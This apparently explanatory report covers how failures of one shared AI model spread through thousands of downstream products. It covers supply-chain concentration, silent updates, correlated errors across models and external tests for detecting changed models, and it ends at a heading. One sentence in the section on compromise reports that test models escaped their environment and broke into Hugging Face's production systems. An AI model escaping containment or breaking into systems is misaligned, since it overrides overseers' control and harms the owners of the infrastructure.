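# Incident response when one AI model fails across thousands of products

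## How thousands of products come to depend on one model, and how it can fail

Incident response is the work an organisation does when a system it runs causes harm or stops working. It includes finding the fault, limiting the damage, telling the people affected and restoring normal service. In the simplest case one organisation does all of this, but when a product runs on another company's AI model, the work is split between companies. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train large general-purpose models. Thousands of other companies send text to those models over the internet and use the answers in their own products, from customer-service chatbots to tools that summarise medical notes. When a model breaks or degrades, the harm appears in those products, while the cause and usually the fix lie with the company that provides the model.

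The provider is the company that develops the model and controls its updates and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model writes. A deployer is an organisation that builds or runs a product on the model. Deployers often reach the model through a host, a cloud or inference company that serves it to them. "Upstream" means on the provider's side and "downstream" on the deployer's. An upstream failure is a fault in a model, or in how it is served, that reaches many deployers at once.

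Public figures give a rough idea of the scale. OpenAI (2025) counted 4 million developers who had built with its models. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 shows 11,900 customers above $100,000, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map the whole network. They started from 36 model providers, searched public documents month by month, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or partners with whom. The map includes about 9,700 organisations. Through supply relationships alone, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 924 are within two steps downstream of Anthropic. The part of the map that concerns models has 1,204 companies, and the best-connected tenth of them hold about 85 percent of the relationships.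 That share is based on documented relationships, not revenue or traffic, and the map lacks private deals. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show even more concentration.

Deployers also find it hard to switch providers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes providers that bundle developer tools and deployment pipelines with their models, which can lock deployers in.

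### One request, from the user to the model and back

When a customer asks an insurer's app whether their policy covers a burst pipe, the insurer's software adds standing instructions to the question, fetches the customer's policy from a database, and sends it all onward with the name of the model to use. The request may first pass through a gateway, a service that gives deployers one connection to many models and chooses where each request goes. It then reaches a host or the provider's own service, where software checks the account, may screen the text for forbidden content, and passes it to a machine that runs the model. The model generates an answer piece by piece. Software may screen the answer too, before it returns by the same route to the app, which formats and displays it.

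A model can pass through several companies before it reaches a user. In the dataset of Cen and colleagues, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, and IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. In the IBM arrangement, both IBM and its client stand between the user and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

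Each party along the route can generally see and control only the components it manages, and typically no one observes all of them, as Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. For a typical request the division looks roughly like this, though contracts vary:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | Whom it knows by name |
|---|---|---|---|
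| End user | The question and the answer | The wording of the question, some settings | The product, seldom the model behind it |
| Deployer | Its own prompts, data and logs, and the text that comes back | Prompts, data, checks on the output, choice of model | Its users, and whichever gateway, host or provider it pays |
| Gateway | Traffic and error rates across many deployers | Which model or host gets a request | Deployers with accounts, and its suppliers |
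| Host | Its own machines, settings, load and errors | Serving software, content filters, when it retires a model | Deployers or gateways with accounts, and the provider |
| Provider | The model, its update history, and traffic on its own service | Weights, classifiers, routing, updates | Direct customers; behind a host, perhaps only the host |

The provider knows what changed but often does not know who was harmed. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that providers may lack data about how their models perform in use, while app developers have the data but may be unable to share it because of privacy rules and competition. It adds that without agreed responsibilities, organisations easily end up blaming one another. The person harmed may not even be a user of the app, as when a clinic uses it to summarise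 a patient's notes.

Tracing a bad answer to its source is harder than the table suggests, because the components affect one another. Neumann and Singh give the example of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A company database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the combination as a crisis. The chatbot's server fetches a crisis plan, and an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) writes a therapeutic reply to match the plan. The employee's passing complaint ends up as a formal report. Each component may have worked as its owner intended, so an investigator who tests them one by one could find nothing wrong.

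### What can change while the deployer does nothing

A deployer's product may change over a month even if the deployer leaves its own code untouched. Most obviously, the provider can change the model's weights. It can train them further, replace them with a smaller model that imitates the original, or store them as less precise numbers to save memory and cost, which is called quantization.

Other layers surround the weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. The deployer usually writes one, and a provider or host may add its own. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. Routing software sends each request to a particular machine or variant of the model. Serving software runs the computation and picks each next word from the probabilities the model assigns, a step called sampling. *Silent Updates*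 (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) groups system prompts, classifiers, routing, the tools a model may use and the amount of computation it may use on an answer into a "system layer" separate from the weights. A silent update occurs when a provider changes any of these in a way that affects behaviour and does not publicly disclose the change for a named version and date. Researchers have developed tests to detect silent updates from outside the provider.

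Two hosts can also offer the same model under the same name but serve it differently. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not have. The hosts Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Together AI discloses the compressed number format it uses, but Groq does not disclose its precision. A deployer comparing notes with another company therefore needs to ask about the host as well as the model.

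### Snapshots and aliases

Providers give deployers some protection against model changes by offering two kinds of model name. A snapshot is one fixed version with its own identifier, while an alias is a name that stays the same even though the snapshot behind it may change. An alias spares the deployer the work of moving to each new version, but it also lets behaviour change on a day the deployer did not choose. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat over nineteen months. For its older models, Anthropic typically moves an alias within a week of a new snapshot's release, and it recommends specific versions for live products.

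A model's name can mislead deployers about whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. Abraham and Bucknall list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one place and describe the 4.6 identifiers as fixed in another, and a deployer could easily make the same mistake. Of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined, five document a snapshot that deployers can pin, meaning name in their code so that requests always go to it. Only two of the nine publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently stands for.

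Pinning a product to a model snapshot fixes the weights, but some other parts of the service can still change. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier. It also warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour, and that such an update is the most likely cause when a stable identifier starts to behave unexpectedly. Snapshots also expire, at different times on different hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. This gap can help a deployer during an incident, because an older version may still be running at another host.

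### Five kinds of upstream failure

The simplest failure is an outage, in which the model does not answer or answers too slowly to use. An insurer's chatbot returns an error message, and so does every other product on the same service. The deployer knows within minutes that something is wrong, but may not know whether the host or the provider is at fault.

A drop in quality is much harder to notice when it produces no error message. Suppose a host is short of capacity and moves a model to a less precise number format. Every request still returns an answer, but the answers get a little worse on long documents or arithmetic. A monitoring system that counts failed requests shows nothing unusual.

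Faulty behaviour after an update is a specific new error that begins when the provider changes something. For example, a model may start dropping a word it should keep. Providers have published accounts of such cases. The start date is a valuable clue if the deployer can learn it, and the provider may be able to undo the change.

An exploitable flaw can exist for months before anyone is harmed. A flaw is a condition that allows unsafe, insecure or otherwise unwanted behaviour. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. In an example from Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before any reviewer sees the first. If many products rely on that classifier, a phrasing that gets past it in one product may work in the others. A public warning also reaches attackers, which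 makes it harder to decide whom to tell and when.

The fifth kind is compromise, in which an attacker, human or AI, gains unauthorised access to the model, its files or the machines that serve it. According to news reports collected by Cen and colleagues, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes AI models. The reports they quote do not mention altered models. An intruder with such access might be able to tamper with files that many deployers use, and restoring an earlier version would not help much while the intruder still had access.

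These kinds of failure overlap. An update can cause an outage, and a deployer who sees only worse answers cannot tell a quality drop from a faulty update until someone upstream checks whether the answers got worse after an update.

### The steps of a response

To detect a failure, Microsoft suggests watching for unusual outputs, shifts in how confident the safety classifiers are, and sudden rises in user reports. The next step is triage, which means deciding how serious a report is, where its cause lies and who must act first. Seriousness depends on how the model is used, and Microsoft contrasts wrong medical guidance with wrong trivia from the same model. The provider may be badly placed to judge seriousness because it can't see how a product uses the model.

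Notification means telling those who are affected or who can act. When a shared model fails, deployers have to notify the provider, and the provider has to notify deployers who have not noticed the problem. Microsoft recommends setting up channels in advance between security, engineering, legal, ethics, communications and customer-support staff. These channels suit a failure inside one firm, but they do not cover notification between companies, which is harder.

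Containment stops the harm from growing, and it can begin before the cause is known. Microsoft wants at least one containment measure, such as blocking known bad inputs or restricting access, ready to run within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. It also wants broader measures in the first 24 hours and a fix at the source over days or weeks. A deployer can switch to its fallback, which is the other model, simpler system or human process it uses when its main model is unreliable. A provider can roll the service back to an earlier version or configuration.

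During recovery, responders restore normal service and check that the fault is gone. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, one successful test proves little, and Microsoft advises a monitoring period after each stage. Responders also deal with damage already done. For example, rolling back a model that summarizes patient records can correct future summaries, but the faulty ones stay in patients' files. In the last step, review, responders work out why the failure happened, why nobody caught it sooner and what to change.

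### A hypothetical case: the missing "not"

This example and its numbers are invented. A provider updates a model one Monday without changing the name that deployers use for it. From then on, the model drops the word "not" from one summary in 500. A clinic, an insurer and a law firm all use the model to summarise documents, and none of them knows that the other two are customers.

The clinic produces 600 summaries a week, the insurer 1,500 and the law firm 500. On average, 1.2 of the clinic's summaries are faulty each week, 3 of the insurer's and 1 of the law firm's. The errors read smoothly, so staff catch perhaps a quarter of them. After four weeks, the clinic and the law firm have each noticed about one error and the insurer about three. If 4,000 deployers each use the model for 1,000 summaries a week, it produces 8,000 faulty summaries every week.

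At the clinic, a note that a patient should not take ibuprofen has become advice to take it. The doctor dictated the note, and the clinic blames the dictation software, which often drops short words. The insurer finds a summary that lists flood damage as covered, when the policy excludes it. Its engineers shortened their prompt two weeks earlier to get briefer summaries, and that change might well have led the model to drop a word. A lawyer at the law firm reads that a tenant is liable for repairs, when the lease says the tenant is not. The firm keeps several drafts of every lease, and a partner assumes that the system used an old one. Firms that train a model further on their own documents could also suspect that training. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on proprietary legal data.

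All three guesses are reasonable. Each company has seen its own prompts and data cause errors before and can inspect both, and the model returned no error message. Running the same document again will almost certainly produce a correct summary, which seems to confirm that the problem was a passing glitch or that a small change to the prompt fixed it. A deliberate test can also miss the fault. If the insurer runs 100 new documents through the model and the errors fall at random, the chance that every summary is correct is 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 82 percent.

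Suppose all three write to the provider anyway. The clinic cannot attach the patient's note, and the law firm cannot attach the lease. The provider's support desk receives one message about a drug, one about a flood and one about a tenant, and has little reason to file them together.

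## Measurements of whether systems built on shared models fail together

If the provider in the invented case knew that products built on the same model tend to fail together, it would have a reason to connect its three complaints. Researchers have tested that idea, mostly with hiring in mind, by asking whether employers that buy similar software all reject the same applicant. They use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same components.

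### The homogenization ratio

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the effect. Suppose that everyone in a group deals with the same set of systems. The observed rate is the share of people whom every system fails. The expected rate is the share that independent failures would produce, which is the product of the systems' separate failure rates. The measure divides one by the other:

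homogenization = observed rate of failure by every system ÷ (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …)

A value of 1 is what independent failures would produce, and a value above 1 means that failures fall on the same people more often than that. A value of 0 means that every person gets a correct result from at least one system.

Three employers might each use a screening program that wrongly rejects 10 percent of applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three wrongly reject the same person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, which is 100 people among 100,000 applicants. If the employers run identical programs on identical applications, all three wrongly reject the same 10 percent, or 10,000 people. The ratio of the actual joint rejection rate to the rate expected from independent errors is 1 in the first case and 10 divided by 0.1, or 100, in the second.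 Each employer sees a 10 percent error rate in both cases, so none of them can tell from its own records which case applies.

The ratio also rises as systems become more accurate. Three identical programs that each fail 1 percent of people have a ratio of 10,000, because three independent programs would all fail the same person only once in a million cases. These programs harm a tenth as many people as the identical programs in the example above, so a high ratio is hard to interpret without the observed rate.

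### Shared training data and shared base models

Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether systems with common components fail the same people. To test the effect of shared training data, they trained models on public records, including German credit contracts and US census responses, to predict things such as whether a person has a job or health insurance. They compared models trained on the same records with models that were each trained on a separate sample of the same size. Sharing records generally made failures more homogeneous across three data sets and four types of model, with some exceptions. Error rates were nearly identical in the two groups, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the difference.

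The results for shared models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, a large image model from OpenAI, to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch on the photographs alone failed more alike than the adapted models, the opposite of what the team expected. They suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the photograph collection, while CLIP's much broader training protected the adapted models. With RoBERTa, a language model, failures were most alike when the team left the base model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. The language experiment included no models without a shared base, so it shows only that the method of adaptation affects how alike the failures are.

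Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues, in *Generative AI Governance*, studied conditions closer to those of real deployers. They used application records from eight US firms, covering 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one of them. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, separately on each firm's past hiring decisions. The eight screeners tended to wrongly reject the same people. Simpler statistical models predicted callbacks about as well overall but did not show this overlap. The findings are preliminary and come from a version of Llama 2 that is small by current standards, but they suggest that a weakness in a base model can survive separate fine-tuning by companies that never exchange data. Together with the CLIP result, they give a provider reason to check each type of adaptation during triage, since a fault in the base model may show up in some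 products and not in others.

### Commercial systems and hiring tools

A follow-up study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), examined commercial products instead of laboratory models. Stanford HAI's article about the study, *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), describes an audit of nine systems from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, with 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. The systems recognised facial emotions, spoken commands or the sentiment of a text. The study compared three competing systems on each of eleven data sets. On every data set, all three failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

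On one set of spoken commands, for example, the systems failed on 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent of recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 2.7 percent, but they did so on 12.9 percent, a ratio of almost 5. Calculated the same way, the ratios for the other data sets range from about 3, on film reviews, to roughly 260, on another set of spoken commands. On that second set of commands, all three systems failed on only 1 percent of recordings, but the best system failed on only 1.9 percent, so about half of its errors could not have been corrected by either competitor.

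Part of the overlap comes from hard cases. Toups and colleagues found that the systems failed together more often on images that human labellers disagreed about. But the systems also failed together on some images that people found easy. Difficulty alone would explain the pattern only if roughly a quarter of all examples were about 3.5 times as hard as average. People share errors too, and on 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' mistakes overlapped more than those of two AI models. The team could not test whether the commercial systems shared training data or components, because the vendors do not disclose them.

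*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), presented at the FAccT conference, is the largest study of real decisions. It covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play short online games, and a model trained for the position compares their play with that of current employees. Recruiters are unlikely to consider anyone the model does not recommend.

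Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendations. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average, so if rejections were independent, about 3 percent of these applicants would have received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received none, compared with roughly 0.02 percent if rejections were independent. These estimates are crude because rejection rates vary widely between positions, but the study's more careful baseline also shows a clear excess of people rejected for every position.

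Most of that excess does not come from employers using the same model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company. An applicant scored twice by the same model received the same score both times, but this happened to few applicants. Far more often, different models from the same vendor scored them. These models relied largely on the same games, and the vendor reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

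The team reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and found that rejections coincided about as often as independence predicts. The contrast suggests that sharing a vendor makes rejections coincide more often, although the firms in that experiment hired for different jobs and used a mixture of people and software. The team also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants against 495 models. None was rejected by all of them, and the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. In a simulation closer to real behaviour, where people apply for only some jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

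The study has no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so it shows that rejections coincide but not how many were mistakes. Screening by games may also differ from screening by résumé.

### Different models with similar errors

Keeping a second model from another company as a fallback gives a deployer less protection from a shared fault if the two models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 language models using a résumé-screening task and two public leaderboards, which rank models on common sets of questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and more options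 per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random choice. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. Larger and more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Deployers usually want a leading model as both their main system and their fallback, which makes the two more likely to share errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed especially often, giving the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

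Later studies suggest that the overlap varies greatly with the task and the pair of models:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. Errors of leading judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family. A leading judge paired with an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07.
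- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically fall between 0.1 and 0.3.

Correlation on its own does not tell a deployer how often both models will fail. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ:

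rate at which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10 and 5 percent and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5 percent of cases. If the better model errs only where the other does, both are wrong in 5 percent of cases, ten times as many, with each model's accuracy unchanged. The formula also shows why switching to a different family of models may achieve little. When two models are each wrong 10 percent of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one of them with a model that is wrong 5 percent of the time reduces joint errors to 2.9 percent.

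Those two correlations come from the study's own tests, in which pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judged whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a pair accepted the same false statement almost as often across families (8.9 percent of the time) as within them (9.8 percent). With a second method, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

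Measuring how different models are can help a deployer choose ones that are less likely to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers together, where greater compression suggests that the answers share structure. When groups of five models voted on answers, groups chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, which is a useful reduction but still far from what independent models would achieve.

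### The study of 67 models and its correction

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on the same question. When that happens, neither voting nor any rule for choosing between the models can produce a correct answer. The paper reported that all 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2 percent. It concluded that correlations between pairs of models greatly understate the risk that all models fail together.

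*CO · FAILURE* (2026), Chen's project page, reports an audit that traced all 17 cases to errors in the evaluation: 16 grading defects and one answer that had been cut short. Some entries in the answer key, such as "864 inches²", were in a form that no model's answer could match. The corrected count is 0 of 330, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 percent. On the other benchmarks, the audit found one genuine case, among 124 direct-answer questions, and reviewers considered that question ambiguous.

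The correction does not contradict Kim and colleagues, because two models can share many wrong answers while at least one of the other 65 gets each question right. A deployer with one fallback should care more about the errors its two models share, since it cannot call on all 67 or know which of them is right. The faulty answer key made 67 models appear to share a weakness. A deployer whose main model and fallback fail on the same cases should therefore check its own tests and data before blaming the models.

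### What incident response can act on

Discussions of monoculture can conflate three situations that call for different responses: many products using one model, different models making similar errors, and failures happening at the same time.

When many deployers use the same model, its provider can investigate the fault, warn its customers and change the model. Krishnan and colleagues' experiment and the 42 shared hiring models are relevant to this situation, but most of the numbers above describe different models with similar errors. In that case no single provider can correct the problem for everyone, and there may be no recent update to undo. Such measurements are useful before an incident, when a deployer chooses its fallback and tests it on the cases its main model gets wrong. Some attacks also transfer between models, so changing provider may not remove an exploitable flaw.

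None of these studies measures whether failures begin at the same time, although outage records can show this directly. The homogenization ratio cannot detect a shared start. Suppose the clinic, the insurer and the law firm in the invented case had all summarised the same document. The updated model drops a "not" at random from one summary in 500, so the chance that all three summaries are wrong is 0.002 × 0.002 × 0.002. Independence predicts the same figure, so the ratio is 1, even though every error has the same cause. But the errors all began on the same Monday. A provider that receives scattered complaints should therefore ask when each deployer's error rate rose, and which model version and host it was using. Incident response can do most when failures share both a model and a starting date, because the provider then has a specific change to examine and perhaps reverse.

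### The case for sharing a model

Sharing a model also has advantages, since few deployers could afford to build a large one of their own. Bommasani and colleagues noted in their 2022 paper that sharing spreads the cost and that one improvement can benefit everyone who builds on the component. A provider with thousands of customers can pay for more testing than a clinic can, and can fix a fault once for all of them.

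The hiring study shows that central testing can miss a problem even when the tester has the data to find it. The vendor tried to remove bias from each model, and its own analysis of results pooled across all clients found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found such disparities against Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions. A model provider that monitors average quality across all traffic could likewise miss a fault that affects only one kind of document.

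Improving a model also does not necessarily fix the failures that people have already encountered. When one of the commercial systems in Toups and colleagues' study improved, only 10 percent of its newly correct answers were on cases that both competitors had failed, although such cases made up 27 percent of those it could have corrected. On one data set, Amazon's system corrected 78 cases that all three systems had failed, but its new errors meant that all three now failed another 78. The study did not test emergency repairs to a shared model, but its results are a good reason for providers to rerun the reported failures after a fix and check for new ones.

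A central fix may automatically reach deployers who use a model alias, but those who pinned a faulty snapshot have to learn of the problem and switch to another version.

In hiring, some of the apparent harm from sharing a model shrinks when the whole market is considered. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms' decisions were independent. If all the firms used one model, the figure would be 75 percent. But in a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person and each person could take one job, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. Favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. The firms did worst with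 a single randomly chosen model and best with the latest models from different companies. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, likewise doubt that passing the first screen matters much beyond its effect on whether a person gets the job.

That defence assumes that applicants are competing for a limited number of places, so one applicant's loss is another's gain. It does not apply to a medical summary that has lost the word "not", because nobody benefits from the error. For such errors, the strongest argument for sharing a model is that the provider can fix it centrally, but none of these studies measured how long that takes. The provider also has to find out that something is wrong before it can fix it. Kathleen Creel, who worked on both the commercial audit and the hiring study, told Stanford HAI that software providers may not know when their systems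 are all failing the same people.

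## Tests that detect a changed model from outside

The clinic in the invented case blamed its dictation software partly because nobody had told it that the model changed on Monday. Deployers and researchers can look for such changes without the provider's help by sending a model the same requests on different dates and comparing the answers. This is not easy, because even an unchanged model does not always answer the same request in the same way.

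### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A setting called temperature controls how serving software samples each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's probabilities. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so repeating a request should produce identical text.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

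The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slowed one test workload from 26 seconds to 42.

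One unexpected answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. A tester has to collect many answers on each of two dates and check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a changed model as a standard statistical problem. The tester sends the same prompts to the service under test and to a reference, which can be an open-weight model that the tester runs or the same service at an earlier date. The test counts how often two answers have the same character or token in the same position. If answers match less often across the two sources than within a single source, the sources probably differ. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent against changes such as quantization and watermarking (a hidden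 statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written).

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran this test on 31 endpoints, each of which was one model served by one company. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models and nine companies. On 11 of them, the answers did not match those produced by the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters the output.

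A large deviation did not always mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the size of the deviation explained only about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences between services. A deployer can use the test to detect when a host serves something unusual, but would need to check results on its own task to learn whether that matters.

### Log-probability tracking

Each of those checks cost less than a dollar, but running them every hour on hundreds of endpoints would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cuts the cost by using more of the information in each reply. Along with the chosen token, some services return the log probabilities of the leading 5 to 20 candidates, which show how likely each one was. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −0.5 means about 61 percent and −3 about 5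 percent.

The test has five steps:

1. Send a one-token prompt, the letter "x", and request one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. Repeat this several times in each of two periods, because the values fluctuate slightly from request to request.
3. For each candidate token, average its log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value in that reply, since the true value cannot be higher.
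4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

The fourth step gives the test statistic S, where n is the number of different tokens in the replies and āᵢ is the average log probability of token i:

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

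Suppose a tester collects ten replies before a certain Monday and ten after it, and three candidate tokens appear in them. The numbers here are invented:

| Token | Average before | Average after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | −1.20 | −0.95 | 0.25 |
| C | −3.00 | −3.15 | 0.15 |

S is 0.60 divided by 3, or 0.20. If nothing changed on Monday, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and splitting the replies another way should give a similar S. The tester therefore pools all 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and calculates S again. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.20 or more, the p-value is 0.004. A tester who had set a threshold of 0.01 would conclude that the model, or something around it, had changed.

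A single letter can reveal a change in how a model summarises leases because fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights, which affects even prompts unrelated to the purpose of the change. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test detected the difference in its continuations of Wikipedia articles.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They report results as AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cost is for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1's prices:

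| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the advantage in overall accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. Log-probability tracking was also better at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions did so only when at least one in 16 was removed, and model equality testing only when at least half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little.

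### The field study of 189 endpoints

The same team then checked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An ordinary significance threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have produced about 45 false alarms a day, so the team used a stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the next, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This rule probably missed small changes.

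It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because the weights are public. Most of the endpoints the team watched served open-weight models, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the result. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in about 11 endpoint-years (one endpoint watched for one year), and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other seven companies had 34 changes in about 32 endpoint-years, or roughly one per endpoint per year.

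In June and July 2025, the team asked some providers about suspected changes it had found by then. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and at least one looks superficial. At the host Chutes, the text of the leading tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of an adjustment to the software that converts tokens into text. Such an alarm would still give a deployer with a sudden rise in errors a date and an endpoint to ask about, though these replies suggest the provider might not answer.

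The method also requires log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, revealed them. Providers can also start blocking the checks. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models for requests made through OpenRouter. This ruled out one-token checks by that route, though OpenAI's own service still accepted them.

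### Border inputs

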